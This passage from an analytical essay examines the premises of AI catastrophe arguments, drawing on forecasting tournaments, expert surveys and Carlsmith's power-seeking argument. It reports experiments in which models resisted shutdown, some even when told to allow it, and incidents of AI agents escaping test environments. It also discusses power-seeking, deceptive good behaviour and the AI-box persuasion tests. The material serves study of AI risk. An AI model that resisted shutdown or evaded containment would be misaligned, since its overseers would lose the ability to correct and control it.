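The project followed a larger tournament in 2022, in which 169 specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in the tournament did not substantially change either side's views, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

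Some of the tournament's short-term questions have now resolved, and in *What did forecasters get right and wrong...?* the institute reports that both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress. Specialists had given the actual results on four tests of AI progress an average probability of about 25 per cent, and superforecasters about 10 per cent. But across all 38 resolved questions, forecasters' accuracy did not correlate with their views on long-term risk, so the results do not show which side to trust about catastrophe.

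Since 2023 the institute has looked for better questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to build networks of forecasting questions, chosen for how much the answers should change an estimate of the risk. In a pilot survey that METR (2025) ran with the institute, eight experts and ten superforecasters made forecasts conditional on hypothetical test results. For one question, they estimated how likely AI progress would be to more than triple in speed if AI matched the best human researchers at AI research tasks by 2027. Questions like this test how much a conclusion depends on a premise, even one that nobody disputes.

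In the Forecasting Research Institute's mid-2026 survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent if progress up to 2030 was slow and 10 per cent if it was rapid. Assuming rapid instead of slow progress therefore raises the estimate by roughly eight percentage points, though the two scenarios leave out intermediate rates of progress. These figures are not comparable with those of 2023, because the survey had different participants and defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the world's people within five years.

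Optimists and pessimists in that survey agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a very large one happened.

Experts and superforecasters now nearly agree on some questions. In 2025 and again in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a technology as important as electricity. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them in nine months. The most likely reason is that both groups had watched AI improve. But their agreement is reassuring only to the extent that they reached it in different ways.

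### What AI experts know about the case for concern

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, and describes two outlooks. Some experts see AI as a controllable tool, and tend to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that the risk of catastrophe is exaggerated. Others see AI as an uncontrollable agent and expect advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation. The two outlooks are less distinct than they sound, because Field linked beliefs with correlations as low as 0.25.

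He also asked about basic concepts from safety research, including *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Of the experts, 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well. (Field's own summary mistakenly gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it.) A third had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard the name.

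Experts who knew AI safety concepts were more worried. Of those familiar with *scalable oversight* (methods for supervising systems more capable than people), 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn AI off if it behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research.

That is possible, but people who already worry about AI also have more reason to learn the vocabulary. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that the risks are overstated was only 0.23, so knowledge of the term accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that opinion. Field also had each participant read one of four short articles, three of them warnings about technology, and found no clear effect on their views. Reading a short article is a weak test of whether knowledge changes minds, and only 87 people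 got that far in the survey.

The sample has other problems. About 10 per cent of those invited replied, and people interested in safety may have been more willing to reply. At most about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

Like the other two studies, Field's began with disagreement. He took his nine statements from the most common objections that AI experts had raised in earlier interviews, so a premise no one had objected to was unlikely to become a question. Even so, 77 per cent of respondents agreed with one statement, that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

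### Funders, forums and co-authors

*Whose Safety?* (2026), a critique from outside the field, calls the AI safety community dynamic but insular, with its own terminology, shared methods and overlapping funding networks. That description would also fit the field of Russian military studies before 2022. The critique also cites Gebru and Torres, who trace the AI safety field's ideas to eugenics, but an idea's origin does not determine whether it is true.

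The most detailed description comes from Ahmed and colleagues (2024), who conducted an ethnography of the field's online forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. As *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recounts, they found a close-knit community that relied heavily on trust and reputation. They thought it risked becoming a monoculture, in which everyone reasons the same way. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that by building their own intellectual world, AI safety researchers escaped the burdens of academia and perhaps lost some of its strengths.

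Some of the studies in this section came from the same networks. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that counts risks from advanced AI among its main concerns, recommended $150,000 for the 2023 collaboration. The concerned participants were suggested by its staff and by people in the wider effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. Eleven people chosen this way may share premises that other worried experts would question. This does not make the results wrong, and the funder was paying to have its own views challenged.

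Co-authorship is a more systematic measure of separation. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They sorted papers by keyword into safety research, which they associate with loss of control and existential risk, and ethics research, which deals with present harms such as bias. They found that 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within one camp, compared with at most about half if authors had ignored the divide.

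Their other results suggest a less drastic split. They emphasise that 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the camps, but the figure was still 53 per cent when they shuffled the labels. Most of that concentration therefore comes from a few authors having many co-authors. Five or fewer co-authorship links connected 17 per cent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 per cent under random labels. Of authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent had used the vocabulary of both camps.

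Roytburg and Miller blame separate conferences, departments and funding for the divide, but they measured only co-authorship. They also left out preprints and company reports, where much safety research appears.

People in the field have responded to these worries by proposing research norms and by criticising their own community in public. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a code that would require researchers to share their materials and let others verify their claims, so that outsiders could challenge even a tight-knit group. This would help with claims that researchers write down, but less with premises they never state. In the forum discussion of the 2023 collaboration, one commenter argued that safety researchers have more to lose than superforecasters by changing their minds, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history.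 The community publishes such comments on its own forum, so it is at least not closed to dissent.

A shared funder or forum can explain why worried researchers accept the same premise, but it cannot easily explain why their opponents accept it too. Most of the academics in Field's survey and the superforecasters of 2023 came from outside the safety community, and they had good reason to attack a weak premise if they noticed one. A premise that both sides accept must have some other source, such as evidence both have seen or a question both have agreed to argue about. The dispute between safety and ethics researchers may be an example of the second. Ethics researchers complain that speculation about extinction distracts from present harms, and while the two camps argue over which deserves attention, neither has much reason to test the other's beliefs about how AI systems work.

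## The argument for AI catastrophe, premise by premise

Joseph Carlsmith, then a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, wrote out the case for catastrophe as six premises and gave each a probability in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He asked whether AI systems would permanently take power from people by 2070.

He had in mind systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans.

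In 2023 a group of superforecasters estimated the same premises, and Carlsmith reported their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | His total if the premise were certain | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers will be able to build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 7.9% | 80% |
| 2. They will have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 6.4% | 90% |
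| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 12.8% | 58% |
| 4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% | 25% |
| 5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 12.8% | 5% |
| 6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% | 40% |
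| All six | 5.1% | | 1% |

Each probability supposes that the premises above it are true, so Carlsmith could multiply them:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051

By May 2022 he had raised his total to more than 10 per cent. Even in 2021, his low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from 1 to 40 per cent.

If any of the six premises is false, this particular argument fails. The third column therefore roughly shows each premise's load, which is greatest for premises 3 and 5.

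### Systems that plan

In 2021, AI agents that break a job into steps and carry them out were largely a forecast. Companies now sell them, which is good evidence for the first two premises. Carlsmith doubted the second mainly because planning might prove less useful than it seems if collections of specialised systems could do the same work. That may still be true of many jobs, but customers evidently want agents.

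Another doubt is whether such systems really have goals. Some of the experts in Field's survey expect that they never will. The argument requires only that people can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues an objective, whether or not it wants anything in the human sense.

Someone who now considers both premises certain would raise the 2021 total only from 5 to 10 per cent. Most of the argument is about what happens after developers build these systems.

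### Goals nobody intended

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent system might not see for itself that harming people is wrong. Carlsmith gives the example of a program built to lose at chess. More intelligence would make it better at losing, but it would not start trying to win, or to reduce poverty, even after learning what people mean by "good".

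The weak point is "in principle," because intelligence and decent goals might still go together in the systems that developers actually build, which learn from human writing and from people's approval. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell expects something like this. "I don't believe that it wouldn't care about our values," she said of a superintelligent system (quoted in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025).

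The usual reply is that developers select systems by their behavior and don't directly control or understand the systems' objectives. A system might behave well in training for the wrong reason. Older versions of the argument compared developers to King Midas, who wished for the wrong thing, but premise 3 could be true even if developers ask for the right thing.

The well-known orthogonality thesis, if true, shows only that a clever system could have bad goals, so premise 3 also needs evidence about how often training produces them. Carlsmith thought the premise more likely false than true. He thought training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and he expected ordinary tests to reveal many of the remaining problems unless systems hid them. The superforecasters found this premise more likely than he did, so their lower overall estimate must come from later premises.

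### Power as a means

A system with an unintended goal might not do great harm unless it takes drastic action to achieve that goal. The usual reason to expect drastic action is instrumental convergence, the tendency of different goals to require the same intermediate steps. A system can't finish any task once someone switches it off, and extra resources would help with most goals.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds two gaps between this idea and a catastrophe. First, an agent may have many goals, and staying on could help with one but conflict with another, such as doing what people ask. The argument therefore has to say which goals the agent has and how it weighs them. Second, the argument needs agents to resist shutdown when carrying on would cause a catastrophe, which would ruin many of the goals an agent might have, including any that involve people's welfare.

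Two mathematical results are meant to make the case more rigorous. In one, Elliott Thornley proved that, under six conditions, an agent will try to stop anyone from pressing its off button if it prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on. Thorstad answers that the proof leaves out the request to stop. People who urgently ask a system to stop have presumably seen a danger, so the system should treat their request as evidence of one.

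Some invented numbers show what this answer depends on. Suppose a system values finishing its work at 10 and being switched off at 0. An urgent request persuades it that carrying on has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If it values the disaster at −1,000, then carrying on is worth:

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5

The AI should let people switch it off. But if it values the disaster at only −100, carrying on is worth 4.5, so it should resist. The request changes its decision only if it gives enough weight to the harm.

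The other result, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, concerns situations a system never met in training. They assume the system is equally likely to have learned any set of rewards that fits its training. If a new situation offers one way to shut down and many ways to continue, most of those sets will favour continuing. Thorstad objects that current systems learn general lessons instead, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

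He also reviews experiments on whether models resist being shut down. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, all from 2025, avoided the shutdown and kept solving problems 88 to 95 per cent of the time. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted 2 per cent of the time, but Grok 4 still resisted 72 per cent of the time. The most forceful wording reduced Grok 4's rate to 2 per cent. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply.

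Much of this looks like confusion about which instruction mattered, and nothing in the task could have hurt anyone. Thorstad is right that this is weak evidence about catastrophes. But his answers to the two proofs work best for systems that have learned to give real weight to what people want, and premise 3 is about whether systems will learn to do this. He responds that a system can be imperfectly aligned without being indifferent to disaster, and compares it to his dog, which doesn't always obey him but won't eat him.

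Premise 4 therefore gets much of its support from premise 3, and depends on how badly training goes wrong. Carlsmith gave premise 4 a 65 per cent probability, but only assuming that developers were already building such systems and finding them tempting to use.

### Correction

The largest disagreement in the table is over premise 5, to which Carlsmith gave 40 per cent and the superforecasters gave 5 per cent. Replacing his figure with theirs, and keeping his other five estimates, reduces the overall probability from 5 per cent to 0.6 per cent.

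Carlsmith himself stated the case against this premise well. A trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is very far from the end of human control. Failures on that scale would probably lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements. Accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in the United States, and people have refrained from cloning humans mainly for ethical reasons.

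Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a broader objection in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. A very capable system may have little power if nobody gives it money, authority or access to equipment. In a later guide to the essay, they argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design. The commentary *Existential and/or Normal Technology* treats the step from capability to power as the core of the whole disagreement.

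The argument that external limits would constrain an AI system is the best sceptical argument, because it would hold even if developers failed at alignment. But these limits last only as long as people maintain them, and companies have commercial reasons to give useful systems more access. A system might also behave well until it had enough access to do otherwise, or it might pay and persuade people to help it. Although improving its own design would not directly give a system access to things like a bank account, it might make the system better at getting that access.

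Making AI agents safer can also make them less useful. Thorstad describes agents that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained in simple grid worlds to have no preference between a longer and a shorter run. An agent like this has no reason to resist shutdown. It can often collect more coins by pressing a button that extends the game, but it presses the button only about half the time, no matter how many coins it misses by not pressing it. A company that sold such agents might lose customers to a less careful rival. Carlsmith feared that this kind of competition would keep people from correcting problems they could already see.

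Correction takes time, so premise 5 also depends on how fast AI improves. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin improving itself in a loop, and that the resulting systems will make present estimates of AI's limits irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect such a loop to produce superintelligence, because the external obstacles would remain.

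### A lasting loss

Carlsmith defined an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. Someone could accept that AI systems will take over and still deny premise 6, perhaps because they expect those systems to be happy, or to create a good world for their own reasons. He replied that intelligence has not kept people from committing atrocities, and that people should share power with machines only by choice.

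The superforecasters' 40 per cent is surprisingly low. This may be partly a matter of definition. Swoboda and colleagues, for example, recommend using "existential risk" primarily for human extinction, and people can lose power without dying out. Any disagreement over the definition has little practical importance, because most people would want to prevent a permanent loss of control whatever it was called.

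### When multiplying misleads

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first groups to work on alignment, agreed that the risk was at least 5 per cent. But he called that number "much too low" in his *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* and put his own estimate above 77 per cent.

Part of his complaint was about the multiplication. The forecaster Eli Lifland raised a similar concern in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He thought that listing things that must all go wrong pushes readers towards low estimates, because it treats safety as the default.

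Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises gives the chance of only one route to catastrophe. If there were three independent routes, each with a 5 per cent chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent. Carlsmith knew of other routes, such as developers releasing a dangerous system by accident, or a system without all three of his properties seeking power. He called his 5 per cent a lower bound for power-seeking AI, but thought the other routes added only a percentage point or two. He left out catastrophes in which people use AI to seize power.

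Multiplying the premises' probabilities also goes wrong if people forget that the premises may share a cause, just as the town's emergency pumps shared a power line. Careless governments, for example, would make both premise 4 and premise 5 more likely. So if premise 4 has come true, governments are probably careless, and premise 5 is more likely too.

In his reply to reviewers of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith accepted that such errors were possible, but pointed out that refusing to split up a claim can hide how many things it requires. He had also tried a version with three premises, which again gave a probability of about 5 per cent, although he admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

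The superforecasters' figures for the six premises multiply to 0.2 per cent, but their overall figure was 1 per cent. This is probably because each figure summarises a whole group. A few people who gave high answers throughout can raise the group's overall figure without much changing its typical answer on any one premise.

These objections are good reasons not to treat the product as the whole risk from AI. They don't show that the risk is high, because every other route has its own premises, which somebody would also have to estimate.

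### What the sceptical case needs

To reject Carlsmith's argument, a sceptic has to refute only one of its premises. Someone who is confident that AI will not cause a catastrophe by any route needs premises too. Narayanan and Kapoor's work suggests four:

1. AI changes the economy slowly, which leaves time to adapt.
2. The limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems and will hold even if those systems improve themselves.
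3. People can control AI systems without aligning them.
4. People will notice errors and recover from them before the damage becomes permanent.

Evidence on jobs has so far supported the first premise. In 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson found that employment and wages were still rising even in occupations that had seemed vulnerable, such as radiology. The critique *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies.

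Slow adoption also matters less for catastrophes than for jobs. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), noting that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. An AI system that had escaped control wouldn't have to wait either.

It is too early to judge the second premise, but its defenders have said what would count against it. In their guide to *AI as Normal Technology*, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They also admit that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement. In 2025 they thought the field was far from this. That judgment looks less secure now that AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories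 and does a growing share of their research.

Evidence from the past year has weakened the third premise. The same guide says that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". OpenAI and Anthropic have since disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that better computer security would have contained the agents. But if two of the richest AI companies failed to contain them, control is harder in practice than the guide suggests.

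Nobody has reported permanent damage from these incidents, but that is only weak support for the fourth premise. Both sides predicted accidents that people would survive, and Carlsmith expected a good number of smaller failures before any very large one.

How people respond to accidents is more informative. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* discusses an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It then uses two incidents that came to light later, one involving the software service RubyGems and the other an Australian government health portal, to illustrate the danger of underreporting. Underreporting matters here because people can't correct errors they haven't heard about.

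Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest in *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, and they call the American government's record underwhelming. They describe their view of AI as a prescription as much as a prediction. The fourth premise therefore depends on what Dewar called shaping actions, and governments have taken few of them.

These four premises may also fail together. Narayanan and Kapoor expect to be wrong "wholesale" if they are wrong at all, because their beliefs form a coherent view of how technology affects society. Multiplying the probabilities of the four premises as if they were independent would repeat the mistake that critics found in the argument for catastrophe.

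### Disputed premises

The main premises on both sides are cruxes. Each side's argument depends heavily on them and several are vulnerable, but the other side attacks them constantly. In the 2023 collaboration, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the concerned group's strongest cruxes were mostly about alignment (premise 3). The sceptics' strongest cruxes were mostly about lethal technologies and AI systems demonstrating harmful power-seeking, which bear on premises 4 and 5.

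The scrutiny has been uneven. Swoboda and colleagues found hardly any scholarly work that developed the sceptical position systematically, although critics often argued for it in the press. Carlsmith warned that the people he talked to most about AI risk were "heavily selected" for being worried about it, and that he could not fully correct for this. Even so, determined opponents are looking for false premises on both lists, whereas few people at the banks in 2005 were trying to disprove the premise about American house prices.

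## Premises about AI that have already failed

Events have overturned some of the premises in the debate about AI risk. Four of these concerned how machines would get their goals, whether developers would isolate them, how fast they would improve, and what they could never do. These cases can show who had accepted each premise and how much depended on it, but they can't show how often premises fail, because they were picked for having failed.

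### Writing a goal into a machine

Before about 2020, much of the argument about AI risk was over which objective to give a very powerful machine. People would propose rules, and others would think of disastrous ways to obey them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagined asking a genie to rescue your mother from a burning building. If you wish only for her to be farther from the middle of the building, the genie may throw her out of it. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares compared the problem to the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, which he called "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go.

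The people proposing rules and the people finding loopholes both assumed that machines would not understand ordinary requests early enough for that understanding to help, and that developers would therefore need a more exact way to specify a goal. By 2017 MIRI did not expect anyone to write the goal out by hand. Its researchers proposed that machines learn people's preferences from data, as programs learn to recognise cats, but they still expected this to be difficult.

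The premise failed between 2020 and 2023, when GPT-3 and then GPT-4 learned from text what people usually mean. Rob Bensinger of MIRI acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would be this good with language so early.

Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) contends that GPT-4 should have made MIRI's researchers more hopeful. GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person, and its answers were in words people could check. Barnett thought developers would soon be able to use such answers as an adequate statement of human values, which MIRI had expected to be hard to obtain.

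The usual reply is that understanding a value is different from being motivated by it. MIRI's researchers made this point in 2017, before GPT-4 appeared, when they wrote that people can learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction without coming to abhor contraceptives. Barnett accepts the distinction, but points out that MIRI had described both understanding and motivation as hard problems, and that understanding now looks easier.

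How much this should reduce someone's worry depends on how likely they think developers are to get a machine to pursue the goal they specify. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers have a 50 per cent chance of specifying a good goal and, if they do, a 10 per cent chance of getting a machine to pursue it. Their chance of success is 0.5 × 0.1, or 5 per cent. If language models completely solve the first problem, that rises only to 10 per cent. For someone who had put the second chance at 80 per cent, the chance of success would rise from 40 per cent to 80. Soares had long said that most of the problem lay in getting a machine to pursue any chosen goal, so he could accept Barnett's evidence and remain almost as worried.

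It is also debatable whether an average person's judgment is good enough. A powerful machine searching for the outcome with the highest score might find a strange one that its model of human judgment rates wrongly. Barnett thinks it is unreasonable to demand more than human-level judgment, and says MIRI's early essays did not demand it.

Language models weakened another part of the older case. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) explains that the classic arguments treated a machine's goal as a random draw from all possible goals, few of which would leave room for people. Models that imitate human writing seem to have roughly human goals instead. But companies now train these models further by rewarding correct answers to hard problems, which could make them less human. The program AlphaZero learned board games through similar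 training, without imitating people, and often played in ways they found alien.

The people arguing over which goal to choose therefore shared the premise about language, and the conclusion that alignment is hard survived when that premise failed. The conclusion now depends more on the claim that a machine may understand people and still pursue something else. Few people had examined the older arguments closely. In the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel, who supported expanding the field, said the arguments had received too little scrutiny given that people had committed millions of dollars and many careers because of them.

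### The AI box

A second argument was about whether people could safely study a dangerous AI by locking it up. In 2002 Yudkowsky published an imagined exchange in which one person suggests keeping the AI in sealed hardware, with a single channel for talking to its programmers. The other answers that an AI much smarter than people would persuade them to let it out. The first can't imagine being persuaded, so they agree to test the claim with a person playing the AI.

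Yudkowsky had by then run this test twice, against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July. He played the AI, they played the gatekeepers, and they talked for at least two hours over a text channel. He offered to pay $10 if he failed the first test and $20 if he failed the second. Both men let him out. He has never explained how he did it, and his rules forbid either player to reveal anything except the result. He called the tests "strictly anecdotal evidence", but they hardly qualify even as that, because nobody else can read the conversations.

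The rules are more informative than the results. They let only the gatekeeper release the AI and exclude every other way out. Yudkowsky mentioned that a real AI might persuade a night janitor with a mobile phone if security were lax. He also thought a real AI could obviously get loose if the gatekeeper let it send "GET" requests, the kind a browser sends to fetch a web page, but this would not count as a win because the test was only about persuasion.

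Developers later gave models this kind of access themselves. In *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI's researchers described a language model that used the live web in training and when answering questions. They judged the risk very low because the model could only send searches to Bing and follow existing links, and was far too weak to get around those limits. They noted that with access to web forms, it might have learned to edit Wikipedia and cite its own edit as a source. They wanted the burden of proving safety to grow as models became more capable.

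Fifteen months later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) announced that ChatGPT could look up current information, run computations and use other companies' services. The first services included grocery ordering and restaurant search. OpenAI limited its web browsing tool to GET requests and acknowledged that this reduced some risks but did not eliminate them.

Yudkowsky may never have believed that developers would seal their machines, since assuming a perfect box is a good way to argue that no box would work. But the assumption affected the debate much as if he had believed it. People discussed superhuman persuasion at length, and few asked whether a company would want to sell a machine that nobody could connect to anything, a business question that an ordinary software salesman might have answered correctly in 2002.

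The failure of this premise mainly weakened the reassuring conclusion, that isolation would keep people safe until they had checked the AI. That conclusion does not apply to systems that developers never isolated. Yudkowsky's conclusion that people should not count on the box still holds, though for a reason neither side had argued about. Nobody yet knows whether a superintelligent AI could talk its way out.

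In defence of the box's supporters, the models that developers connected were much weaker than the AI in the argument, and a developer could still isolate a stronger one. But that would now mean withdrawing access that customers rely on. Isolation has also proved difficult when developers tried it, since AI agents got out of test environments in 2026.

### The pace of progress

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 left a better record than either of these arguments because its participants gave probabilities. They disagreed most visibly about the risks by 2100. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist put the chance of human extinction from any cause by then at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent. For any catastrophe, including extinction, the figures were 20 and 9 per cent.

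Both groups also forecast what AI would be able to do within a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute later compared the outcomes with the probabilities that each group had given them:

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
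| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at a top maths contest in July 2025. A year later, systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu got perfect scores, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026).

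The participants overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to be capturing at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually were. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change. Expecting little change worked well on many of the questions, but it led to poor forecasts on AI.

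The specialists were less wrong about AI. They gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The outcomes are far from independent, because language models improved faster than expected, which would have raised all the scores together. The four may therefore be worth little more as evidence than a single result. If they were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1. Across all 38 resolved questions, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate.

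The participants shared the premise that AI would improve more slowly than it did, although the superforecasters held it more firmly. The premise was visible to everyone because the organisers had asked about it directly. The participants made a similar mistake to the Lehman Brothers analysts, who listed a fall in house prices as a possibility but gave it too small a probability.

Neither side's conclusion about extinction depended heavily on what AI could do by 2025. A forecaster surprised by an AI's Olympiad medal can still believe that people will keep control of AI, or that they will lose it. But faster progress leaves less time to prepare, so the surprise should have made both groups more concerned.

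### What language models could never do

Some sceptics went beyond predicting slow progress. They thought language models would never do original mathematics because they could only rearrange what people had already written. You On AI Field Guide's *The Riemann Hypothesis* called the most famous open problem in mathematics a place where AI's pattern-matching meets "a wall they cannot cross". The guide is unsigned and carries little authority, but it states the premise clearly enough to test. More careful sceptics would have avoided the word "cannot".

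Results from 2025 did not refute it. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how mathematicians tried the AI system AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36, and fell short on the rest. One of the mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano, thought an expert in the right area might have obtained any one of these results in a few months.

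In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known question. The next problem to be solved was much more famous. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a solution could break down, with some tiny part of the fluid moving infinitely fast. In September about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and proved that it could. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the agents exchanged almost 5 million messages and that the computing cost perhaps several million dollars.

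The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which govern how the prime numbers are spread out. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported in August that its model Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but had raised the proportion of those points known to obey it from at least 41.6 per cent to at least 67.2 per cent. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the whole hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of computer code, and several independent checking programs have confirmed it.

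People deserve much of the credit, and a sceptic could argue that they supplied the originality. The Navier–Stokes proof relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years. As MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) recounts, Alpöge guided the search, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The premise still fails, because human mathematicians also build on one another's strategies, and the agents completed a step that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had not managed.

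Even people who expected AI to solve such problems were mostly surprised by the date. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Superforecasters had given a 10 per cent chance that another of the seven Millennium problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize, would be solved by the end of 2026. In late November 2025, forecasters answering isinlor's question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* had put the chance at 38 per cent. Many people on all sides therefore doubted that it would happen so soon, but only some sceptics believed that AI could never do it.

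The failure of that premise removes one argument that AI is harmless. It does not affect the argument that a capable system may have little power over its surroundings, which never assumed AI was bad at mathematics. Williams also says the ability to prove theorems may not extend far beyond subjects like mathematics and programming.

The proof is also awkward for some people who worry about AI risk. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that was asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turned the solar system into computing hardware to do it. Yudkowsky responded to the proof by calling the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Claude helped prove it without seizing any resources. This is weak evidence about how a much more powerful system would behave, since Claude had no means of doing what Bostrom described. But it suggests that an AI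 can reach this level of mathematics well before it can do the other things Bostrom imagined.

People wanted to break the supposed barrier in mathematics, and OpenAI spent millions of dollars on one problem. Nobody set out to test the premises that machines would come to understand ordinary requests too late, or that developers would isolate them. Companies showed that both were false while making products that people wanted to use. Nobody was trying to prove the tournament's participants wrong about the pace of progress either, but the organisers had made them give a numerical forecast.

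## Premises that opposing sides of the AI debate share

People debating the AI box disagreed about whether an AI could talk its way out, but hardly anyone asked whether developers would build the box. The present debate may also rest on shared premises that few people question. Nobody has searched for them systematically, so any list is a matter of judgment. Five are good candidates because people on both sides need them for their forecasts or for the plans they recommend.

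### Behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use

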